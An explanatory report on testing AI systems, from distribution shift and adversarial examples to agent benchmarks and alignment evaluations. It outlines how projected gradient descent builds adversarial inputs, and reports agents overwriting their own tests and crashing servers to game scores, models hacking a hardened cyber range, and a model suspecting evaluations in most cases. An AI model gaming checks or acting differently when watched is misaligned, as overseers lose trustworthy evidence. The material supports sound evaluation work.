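In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), Platte, Thomanek and colleagues measured the effect of changed conditions in two old mines in Germany. Satellite navigation does not work underground, so the team trained models to locate a person from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field, which a smartphone can record. In one mine, the models had to distinguish 95 locations, most of them defined by a 25-metre stretch of tunnel and a walking direction.

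The team trained 112 versions of the model and tested each in three ways. When they split the recordings at random, the median precision (the share of correct predictions, averaged over all locations) was 0.992. It fell to 0.797 on a phone that had supplied no training data, and to 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were new. The random split inflated precision partly because of leakage. The models' inputs were overlapping stretches of recording, and in some versions neighbouring stretches shared 99.86 percent of their data.

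The random split was also a poor guide for choosing a version. Among the 83 versions that scored above 0.95 on it, those with higher scores tended to do worse with a new phone or person.

After 34 months, the team tested the unchanged models again with a newer phone. For the best type of input, the score appeared to fall by 47 points, from 0.656 to 0.187. Half of this fall occurred because only 42 of the 95 locations were still accessible and the calculation scored the others as zero. Another 21 points disappeared if a neighbouring location counted as correct, which is partly fair because the team had to reconstruct the positions of removed markers. But this allowance also raises the score for guessing. Platte and colleagues therefore conclude only that changes in the magnetic signal lowered the score by at most 23 points.

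The cause of a fall in performance is also hard to identify in medical models. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a model that found 76.2 percent of diabetics in its original data but 68.7 percent in outside data. The share of its alarms that were correct fell from 43.8 to 22.3 percent. Diabetes was rarer in the outside data, which lowers this share even if the model works equally well. The outside data also relied on patients' own reports of their diagnoses instead of laboratory results. Testers who see such a fall should find out how much of it comes from the model before they recommend a remedy.

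### Inputs from outside the domain

If a green part reaches a line that normally paints only red and blue ones, the scratch detector will still classify it as scratched or intact, because it has no other possible output. A separate mechanism has to recognise unfamiliar inputs and hand them to a person. Schweighofer and colleagues define an input x as out-of-distribution, or outside the domain, if

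p(x) ≤ ε

Here p(x) is the probability density, which describes how common inputs like x are in the domain, and ε is a small threshold. Nobody can calculate p(x) exactly for photographs, so detectors estimate it or use a substitute. Some measure how far a photograph is from the training photographs. Others compress and reconstruct each photograph with a network trained on normal parts, and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning. A density threshold can exclude legitimate but rare parts, and a higher ε excludes more of them.

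For certification, Schweighofer and colleagues require developers to list the unusual situations they expect and collect test data for each. The developer sets the threshold on one set of data and measures the mechanism's performance on another. Suppose the mechanism flags 1 percent of normal parts, and in the test it flags 285 of 300 green parts (95 percent) but only 120 of 300 photographs taken through a dirty lens (40 percent). Reporting only the average of 67.5 percent would hide the fact that it misses most of the photographs taken through a dirty lens.

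Researchers often report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher warning score than a random normal one. This helps in comparing mechanisms, but it does not show how many alarms staff will face. If one in 1,000 parts is green, a line that makes 1,000 parts a day will produce about 11 alarms a day, ten of them false, and workers may soon ignore them all.

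A tester can draw random samples from the domain but not from everything outside it, so the detection rates apply only to the situations on the list. The list may omit some situations, such as a fly on the lens. Logs from real operation can help extend it, but TÜV Austria's auditors have found systems that kept no record of when the fallback took over. They have also found input checks that nobody had tested separately.

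Testers can also move away from the domain in steps. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) recommends comparing a medical model's performance on patients who differ more and more from those in the development data. If performance drops sharply, the hospital needs a way to flag unusual patients. A gentle decline is encouraging, but one outside data set cannot represent every kind of unusual patient. For the scratch detector, a tester could dim the lamp step by step and limit permitted use to light levels at which accuracy still meets the requirement.

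### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker could deliberately use stickers like those Danos described in the TÜV Nord interview, for instance to make a car read a 30 km/h sign as 130. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that solves

max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where f is the model, y is the correct answer and L measures how wrong the model's output is. The limit r keeps the change small. For digital images, a common limit lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A tester who studies stickers would limit the area they cover instead.

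A common way to search for δ is projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how to alter each pixel to increase the error, makes a small change in that direction, trims the total change back to the limit if necessary, and repeats. Robust accuracy is the model's accuracy under such an attack. If a model reads 950 of 1,000 signs correctly before the attack and 600 after it, its robust accuracy is 60 percent.

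This figure is only an upper limit, because a better attack might have fooled the model on some of the remaining 600 signs. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models thought to be reliable did much worse when researchers combined several kinds of attack. Some defences only hide the information that the standard attack uses to work out how to change the input. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers broke seven of nine defences from a leading conference in 2018 for this reason, and later broke all thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 that they examined.

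Even the combined attacks can miss a weakness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) discusses defences that give the model extra "dummy" categories as decoys. Standard attacks stop once they have pushed the image into a decoy category, which does the defender no harm, so the defence appears much stronger than it is.

Unlike properly sampled painted parts, new attacks may not resemble old ones, because attackers can study the defence and design an attack for it. A confidence interval for robust accuracy accounts for uncertainty from the random choice of images, but not from the choice of attack. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore ask for an analysis of possible attack routes, an assessment of possible defences and a test with current attack methods suited to the model. If the developer has added a defence, the tester also has to measure how much it helps.

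Attacks that fool an AI model may fail against a whole car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four commercial car models, using altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. However, some attacks worked every time on a particular car.

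One reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the camera could recognise it. If the attack has a 90 percent chance of success at each of 20 independent moments, it hides the sign in only about 12 percent of attempts. The same memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because that attack has to succeed only once. Tests on the model alone can therefore make a car look more or less vulnerable than it is.

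Danos seems too hopeful in expecting that a system well defended against manipulation would also withstand natural disturbances. Training a model on manipulated images is one of the few defences that have remained effective, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it does not protect against other types of attack, so there is little reason to assume that it protects against snow. Danos also suggested adding radar and lidar as backup sensors. These help a car detect obstacles, but neither can reliably read the number on a sign.

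### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Formal verification can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of, within stated limits. For a given image, it proves that no change smaller than r alters the model's answer. Exact proofs are difficult for large networks, so researchers often use randomised smoothing, which gives a related guarantee. The system classifies many copies of an image with random noise added, and the most frequent answer wins. If that answer has a probability of at least p, no change smaller than

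R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, R is 0.58, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image by 8 steps out of 255 gives a size of about 12, or 21 times this radius. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* likewise describes the guaranteed range as typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and the computing cost as substantial. Because the system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee also has a small probability of error.

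The guarantee applies to one image at a time and does not show that the original answer was right. A model that read every sign as 30 km/h would be perfectly robust in this sense. The proof also does not cover stickers, snow or a new camera unless someone can describe those changes mathematically. Proofs are more useful for a small network with a few numerical inputs, such as one that must close a valve whenever the pressure exceeds a fixed value.

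### Whether the stated confidence is right

Many systems give a confidence value with each answer. Kulaga's *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* describes a car park where a camera reads number plates and drivers take a paper ticket only if the model is unsure. An overconfident model lets drivers in without a ticket after misreading their plates, which causes trouble at the exit, while an underconfident one makes many drivers take tickets they don't need.

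A model is calibrated if its answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. To check this, the tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence. Suppose 1,000 plates give these results:

| Average stated confidence | Plates | Read correctly | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
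| 60% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of plates in each group:

0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5 percentage points

The model is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third. If the tester merges the last two groups, their errors partly cancel and the result falls to 5.5 points, although the model has not changed. The tester should therefore set the groups in advance.

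A low calibration error also does not guarantee that the confidence values are useful. The model read 815 plates correctly, so if it had given 81.5 percent for every plate, its calibration error would have been zero, but the car park's operator could not have told which drivers needed a ticket. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) warns more generally that the three most popular checks together do not cover every requirement. The operator should also check the error rate among the answers the system accepts. If the system accepts only the first group, 60 of the 600 drivers will have a misread plate.

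The reason for low confidence matters too. A dirty plate may be unreadable for any model, and more training data would not help (aleatoric uncertainty). A foreign plate may be clear but unfamiliar, and more data probably would help (epistemic uncertainty). One way to distinguish the two is to train several models and compare their predictions. If each model gives "B" and "8" equal probability, the character itself is ambiguous. If half the models give "B" a probability near 100 percent and the other half do the same for "8", the training data was insufficient. The average is 50 percent in both cases, so the difference is visible only in the individual predictions.

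A model's confidence values can become unreliable when conditions change, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out. The model may therefore be most overconfident on the inputs where its operators most need a warning, so a tester should repeat the calibration check under each unusual condition on the developer's list.

DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better known as DIN SPEC 92005, is a German specification on the subject. Its requirements and recommendations fall under twelve headings, including the sources of uncertainty, statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence, and how people can understand the results. Another heading, on integration into the whole system, includes the example of traffic sign recognition with an "uncertainty wrapper", a component around the model that uses outside information to estimate how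 reliable an answer is. In rain, the wrapper might lower the confidence even if the model detects no problem. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* recommends such wrappers as a way to meet the requirements, but the institute helped write the specification and has developed wrappers for years.

According to AI Standards Hub's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a catalogue entry for the specification, the document does not set uncertainty criteria for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area. A tester can use the specification to check whether a developer has dealt with uncertainty properly, but needs a separate risk analysis to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. The German company IABG, which initiated the specification, expects an international successor, ISO/IEC TS 25223, by early 2028.

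### Monitoring a system in use

After release, the inputs may change while the correct answer for each input stays the same, for example when a factory installs a new lamp above the production line. This is called covariate shift. In concept drift, the correct answer changes for some inputs, for example because the customer now counts hairline marks as scratches.

Inputs are easier to monitor, because nobody has to determine the correct answers. Schweighofer and colleagues compress each photograph into a few numbers, then test whether the recent values and the original ones could come from the same distribution. They justify this with a limit on how much the average error can change:

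|err_p − err_q| ≤ d(p, q)

The left side is the difference in the model's error between the old domain p and the new domain q. The right side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between p and q in the probability of any set of inputs. If the share of red parts rises from 20 to 40 percent and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.2, so accuracy can change by at most 20 points. If a detector is 98 percent accurate on blue parts and 80 percent accurate on red ones, its accuracy falls by only 3.6 points, from 94.4 to 90.8 percent.

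A large shift in the inputs may therefore do little harm. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour classifier on 20 batches of data from each of two new sites. All the batches differed clearly from the original data, but the measured shift did not reliably predict whether performance would drop. The formula also assumes that the correct answers stay the same. If the customer changes the definition of a scratch, the photographs will look the same and an input monitor will not detect the change.

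Staff therefore also need to inspect some parts themselves, both regularly and after an alarm. If they check 100 random parts a week and the detector is 94 percent accurate, the standard error is 2.4 points, so they could easily miss a fall to 90 percent in any one week. Pooling four weeks of checks halves the standard error. The labels need checking too. *dashi* (2026) presents software for tracking performance batch by batch and simulates a case in which the coding of diabetes diagnoses becomes inconsistent, then recovers after staff are retrained. Updating the model to fit the inconsistent codes would have been the wrong response.

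In December 2025, DIN published a second German specification, DIN SPEC 91527, *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (Weimer, Meyer-Vitali and colleagues, 2025). It also considers flawed updates and worn sensors, but not attacks. It lists 92 metrics and provides templates for recording how to use them. Operators still have to choose the thresholds that trigger maintenance or a new evaluation, because these depend on how the system is used.

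### Testing a model that keeps changing

The usual remedy for a harmful shift is to retrain the model on recent data. Like any updated model, the retrained one then needs a new performance test. This test has to cover the old conditions too, because retraining on green parts may make the detector worse on red ones. The developer also needs to run a new test after changing the decision threshold or the camera, but not after making the program faster, if they can show that its outputs are exactly the same.

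Reusing the old test parts would give misleading results, though it would save money. Suppose a detector needs 188 correct verdicts out of 200 to pass and gets 180. If its developers learn which 20 parts it got wrong and train it on them, it can pass by correcting only eight of them, even if it is no better on other parts. A detector that passed by luck will also probably pass again on the same parts after a minor update, so the second pass adds hardly any evidence.

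New parts solve this problem, but each test still gives an inadequate version another chance to pass. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two procedures that limit the probability of any wrong pass across a series of updates to, say, 5 percent. In fixed sequence testing, the laboratory tests every version in order at the full 5 percent level. Once one version fails, no later version in the series can pass, however good it is.

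The fallback procedure avoids this by dividing the 5 percent among the planned updates. With four updates and equal shares, the laboratory tests the first at 1.25 percent. If it passes, its share carries over and the laboratory tests the second at 2.5 percent. If the second fails, that 2.5 percent is lost and the third is tested at 1.25 percent. Later versions can therefore still pass after an earlier one fails, but the tests need more data. For a detector with a true accuracy of 94 percent and a requirement of 90 percent, the first test needs about 475 parts instead of 300 for the same 80 percent chance of passing.

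Both procedures suit a manufacturer who updates a model a few times a year. With weekly updates and equal shares, the first test of the year would have a significance level of only 0.1 percent and need about 800 parts. The procedures also cannot correct for leaked test data, and they do not specify which small changes to a model might leave part of the earlier evidence valid. Schweighofer and colleagues leave that question to further research, along with the question of who is responsible when a customer adapts a certified model.

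A laboratory could also examine the training recipe. Platte and colleagues trained one version of their mine model 77 times with the same data and settings. In 34 runs, the model collapsed and gave the same location for every input, but the average over all runs was still far above chance. A manufacturer who retrained this model every month might therefore release a good version one month and a useless one the next. A laboratory needs at least 59 runs to be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of retrained models will perform as well as the worst run or better. Repeated training took about 22 hours of graphics-processor time for the mine model, but would be far too expensive for a large language model. It also measures only the variation between runs on the same data, so the manufacturer would still have to test each version trained on new data before releasing it.

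## Testing general-purpose models and agents

The scratch detector gives one verdict per photograph, but a general-purpose model's answer also depends on the wording of the prompt, the time it may spend and the tools it can use. Testers therefore have to fix many more details before they can interpret a score. Two guides from 2026 explain how to do this. On 30 January, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. Comments closed on 31 March, and the news page of NIST's AI centre listed no final version in early December. The International Network's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed in July and adds advice for outside testers.

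Both guides cover evaluations in which a program or another model marks the answers. NIST's three stages are choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The insurer that wants to compare three models on letters about damaged homes has chosen its benchmark, so it is at the second stage.

### Running an automated evaluation

The insurer begins with a protocol that fixes the test letters, prompts, model settings and scoring. The scoring has to be identical for all three models, but the prompts can differ. If employees will use one standard prompt, the insurer should test every model with it. If the insurer wants to know how well each model could do the job, it should look for a good prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another. The letters should resemble real ones, including the spelling mistakes and missing dates.

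Several settings can change the result, so the Network wants evaluators to record them:

| Setting | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Two providers may run the same model with different limits on text length or different numerical precision |
| Temperature | It controls how much the answers vary, though they can vary even at zero |
| Reasoning effort | More effort usually raises both the score and the cost |
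| Attempts per question | A model that may try five times will succeed more often |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |

The insurer's programmers then write the code and number each version, so they can trace every result to the code that produced it. Ready-made software such as Inspect or Moonshot can send the questions, handle errors and keep logs, which makes the evaluation easier for others to repeat.

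The testers start with a handful of letters. If the logs are complete and the scores plausible, they try a larger batch before running the full test. They keep every prompt, answer and score, and label each log as practice or final.

Testers debug throughout the evaluation. A model might score 60 percent because it summarises badly, because it refused letters that mention injuries, or because the provider cut off the long ones. Testers can look for the cause by reading transcripts (the full records of a run) and checking whether their early results roughly match published scores. After fixing a fault, they record it and repeat the affected part of the test.

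The final report gives the margin of error, the settings and the limits of what the test covered. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by researchers at Princeton University, the draft also suggests reporting results for individual questions and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Network's guide adds preregistration, in which testers write down and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they get access to the model. This makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

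### Finding out what a model can do

Elicitation means finding prompts, tools and settings that let a model perform as well as it can. Without enough of it, a test understates the model's ability. Some mathematics tests, for instance, mark a correct final result wrong unless it follows the word "Answer:". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which unstated assumptions about the answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3 percent.

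The harm this does depends on the decision. The insurer might buy the second-best model, while a government institute testing whether a model can break into computer networks might wrongly conclude that it can't. A failed attempt shows only that the model failed with the prompt, tools and budget it was given, so a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs evidence that testers seriously tried to elicit it.

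Tuning the prompt on the test questions, by contrast, inflates the score. Like the team that kept the best of 20 detectors, an insurer that keeps the best of 12 prompts will get a score that is partly luck, and the prompt will probably do worse on new letters.

The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the test items into three sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final result. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning.

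If the insurer has 200 letters, this leaves about 50 for the result. A score of 80 percent then has a margin of error of 11 points either way, which is too wide for most pass-or-fail decisions. The guide acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning items matters more. A laboratory that has to decide whether a system passes should therefore calculate the size of the final set first and use the remaining items for tuning.

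New letters also don't help if the prompt is unrealistic. Employees who write their own prompts in a hurry will probably get worse summaries than an expert who spent a week on the wording. To predict everyday performance, an evaluator should test with prompts that employees wrote.

### Grading by a second model

When a simple program can't score the answers, evaluators often have another language model grade them against a rubric, which describes what an answer must contain to earn each mark. They then compare the model's marks with those of human experts.

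Suppose experts and the grader both judge 200 summaries:

| | Experts: good | Experts: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: good | 150 | 20 |
| Grader: bad | 5 | 25 |

They agree on 175 summaries, or 87.5 percent. But a grader that called every summary good would agree with the experts 77.5 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each side kept its own share of good marks but assigned them at random. In the example, p_e is 0.6925, so κ is 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

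The grader also passes too many summaries, 85 percent compared with the experts' 77.5 percent. The insurer can subtract this 7.5-point difference from the grader's pass rate on a larger set, just as a tester can correct results from simulated parts. The Network's guide mentions prediction-powered inference, a technique of this type. If the grader marks another 1,000 summaries and again passes 85 percent, the corrected pass rate is 77.5 percent with a standard error of 2.7 points. The 200 expert judgements alone would give a standard error of 3.0 points, so the extra 1,000 marks add little. They would add more if the grader made fewer mistakes.

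When comparing three models, the experts should check summaries from each, because a grader may be more lenient with one model's writing style. Applying the same average correction to all three would then favour that model.

Agreement can be much lower when the judgement is difficult. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models choose between competing proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. The test used 92 pairs of proposals, so the margin of error is about 10 points. An evaluator therefore can't treat a grader's agreement with experts on easy questions as evidence that it will agree with them on hard ones.

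Some benchmarks have used graders that were not checked in this way. The grader for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted an empty reply as correct on some tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this error and a fault in the text matching raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percent.

### Faulty tests for agents

An agent is a system in which a model takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, so that they can't damage anything outside it. The result may be a repaired program or a changed flight booking, which is harder to mark than a short answer.

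Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question (task validity), and the marking should report success if and only if the agent has solved the task (outcome validity). They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting. Some of the faults had large effects:

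| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Doing nothing counted as success on tasks that were impossible by design | An agent that did nothing scored 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, software features | Agents could overwrite the tests of their own work | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, programs for graphics processors | The tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape | Scores about 31 points too high |
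| OSWorld, browser tasks | Changes to real websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench, security flaws | The marking looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | Scores about 33 points too high |

On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing outscored one that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35 percent. These results are for the versions examined in 2025, and the developers may have fixed the benchmarks since.

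Testers can detect many such faults with little effort by running an agent that does nothing, another that lists every possible answer, and a program that carries out a known correct solution. If either agent passes or the program fails, the benchmark is faulty. The group's checklist also tells developers to clear all data between tasks, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and avoid live websites. Other researchers have adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, describes a benchmark in which one agent does the task, a second scores the result on hidden data, and a third looks for attempts to game the score.

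A capable agent may also find a loophole that the developers missed. NIST calls it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the developers built it. The model may find the solution, for instance on the internet, or exploit a weakness in the automatic scoring. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, by NIST's AI centre (then called CAISI), explains that the centre had run too many tests for its staff to read every transcript, so it had language models search them.

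On the centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, the search found successful cheating in 4.8 percent of the logs. Agents had crashed the server under attack, and the scoring had counted this as exploiting the intended flaw. On two other benchmarks, the share was between 0.1 and 0.3 percent. These 2025 figures are minimums because the search counted only the cases it detected. NIST recommends reading transcripts, closing loopholes and stating the rules in the prompt. Without a stated rule, two laboratories may disagree on whether an agent that looked up an answer online has cheated, and their scores would then not be comparable.

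### Whether an agent works every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. A customer service agent that handles 90 percent of requests correctly might always fail on refunds, in which case the company can have its staff handle those requests. But if the agent fails on different requests every day, the company doesn't know which ones to check.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure reliability separately from accuracy. They take four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide them into twelve metrics:

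- *Consistency*: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, takes similar steps and uses similar resources.
- *Robustness*: its performance holds when tools fail, data formats change or a user rephrases the request.
- *Predictability*: its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures.
- *Safety*: it rarely breaks the rules, and does little harm when it does.

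For consistency of results, the agent attempts each task several times. If p̂ is its success rate on a task, the score for that task is

C = (2p̂ − 1)²

and the final score is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five attempts give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the metric is meant to be independent of ability. With five attempts, an agent that succeeded or failed by the toss of a coin would still average 0.2, so readers should not take 0.2 as a sign of partial consistency.

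The robustness metrics divide accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy. An agent that falls from 60 to 48 percent when users rephrase their requests scores 0.8. The safety score is

S = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of violations)

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. The group leaves safety out of the overall reliability score, because an average could hide rare disasters. The safety score has a similar weakness. An agent that commits a serious violation in 2 percent of tasks and one that commits a minor violation in 8 percent both score 0.98, although a company would much prefer the minor ones. A certificate should therefore list serious violations separately.

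The study covered 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions and received five rephrased versions. In further runs, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent and changed the data formats. They asked the agents to rate their own confidence after each task and used a language model to search the transcripts for broken rules.

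Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. They usually chose similar types of action in each run but carried them out in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when only the wording of the instructions changed.

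On average, the newer models' confidence matched their success rate more closely, though on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones. The newer models also broke fewer rules in customer service, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

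Faulty marking distorts these metrics too, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the group removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, the agents' calibration improved markedly.

It is unclear how far the results apply beyond this study, which used two benchmarks and one scaffold for each. Another scaffold might retry failed steps and make the same model more consistent. Developers have also released stronger models since mid-2026. The method will probably remain useful longer than the figures, because anyone can repeat it on a new model.

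In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the researchers asked NIST to make reliability a standard objective of evaluation. They drew on an earlier stage of the work, with 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. They recommended repeated runs, rephrased prompts and questions about the agent's confidence. They also recommended that reports distinguish between agents whose work a person checks and those that act alone, since an accuracy of 90 percent may be good enough for an assistant but not for a system that issues refunds unsupervised.

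Repeated runs are needed here to check whether an agent is consistent, which a single run can't show. This purpose differs from estimating accuracy, where extra runs hardly helped in the programming test by Zhou and colleagues. Even five runs and five rephrasings require ten times the work of one run, so a laboratory with a small budget could repeat only those tasks where an unpredictable failure would do real damage.

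### A test outgrown within months

Evaluators of dangerous abilities need tests that the strongest models still fail, and such tests are becoming difficult to build. The UK AI Security Institute measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent tries to take over. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the hardest network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

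The network was hardened, and nobody had planted a way to break in, so the models had to do original security research. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' hacking ability. But the range is now saturated, so to compare these models or their successors, the institute would need a harder network or another measure, such as the time or money an attack takes.

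The report also discloses that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the success rate might be lower without that access. If the institute had not disclosed the error, another laboratory that built the network correctly might have got a different result and been unable to explain it. Readers also need to know that the models' safeguards were off and that nobody was defending the network. These conditions suit a test of what the models can do, but they make the result weaker evidence of how an attack on a well-guarded company would end.

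### Scripts, attackers and ordinary users

Automated tests leave out the people who use a system. NIST's ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) pilot combined three levels of testing. In model testing, an application answers a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday purpose and then fill in a questionnaire.

The applications performed harmless tasks that stood in for more serious ones. One had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for protecting confidential information. Another planned meals for people with allergies and other requirements, to represent risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. The last gave travel advice, to represent the risk that a model confidently makes false statements. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation, so an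 application could not get a good result by refusing to answer.

Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, and NIST combined their judgements with the testers' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. NIST (2025) gives one example for each task:

| Level of testing | Travel | Television | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Attempts to break the rules | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
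| Everyday use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since the applications and tasks differ. Within each column, though, the level of testing matters. Fixed prompts alone would have made the travel and television applications look less risky than they were in everyday use, and the meal planner look riskier. The meal planner's list had only eight prompts, so a few unusual ones, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", can dominate the score.

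Testers and annotators also judged the applications differently. In everyday use of the meal planner, the testers' answers produced a risk score of 2.03, while the annotators' judgements produced 3.56. For the television application, the testers were more critical, with a score of 5.00 against the annotators' 3.58. In 111 of 741 judgements, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. An evaluator who checks a model grader against human judgement should expect some uncertainty in the human marks.

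The pilot shows that the three levels can be combined and that they find different faults. It does not yet provide a certification method, because NIST is still working on how to include measurement uncertainty in the scores.

Uplift studies measure whether AI makes people better at a task than they would be with, for example, an internet search. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to such studies. In the title, "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

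### When a model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests a test, just as a driver may slow down near a police car. The clue might be an invented company or an unusually convenient chance to break a rule. Such clues are unlikely to occur in real use, so the test result may lack external validity.

This matters most for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, for example when it has an opportunity to deceive them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

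Test results could be much weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent cases and finds no misconduct. If the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, the tester can rule out a misconduct rate above 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of the cases and might behave better because of it, the tester can rely on only the other 40. With those, the tester can rule out only rates above about 7 percent at the same confidence level, and even those 40 cases may not be typical of real use.

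The 96 percent figure does not by itself show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. If the model suspects a test just as often during ordinary work, and acts on that suspicion in the same way, the test results may still carry over. To find out, evaluators would need to compare how often the model suspects a test in evaluations and in real use, and check whether its behaviour changes when it does.

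The Network advises evaluators to report every remark suggesting that a model recognises it is being tested, and to discuss how this could affect the result. Language models can search transcripts for such remarks if people check a sample of their findings. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, which makes a transcript with no such remarks weak evidence that the model took the situation for real. Measuring this unspoken recognition is still an open research problem.

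Evaluators can also make the test more realistic by using real documents, working tools and tasks of ordinary length. They could vary the number of clues that a task is a test and compare the model's behaviour across versions. A large difference would show that recognising the test affects behaviour, but a small one could also mean that the model recognised both versions as tests. Field tests and monitoring after release avoid part of the problem because the work is real, but they detect misconduct only after it may have caused harm.

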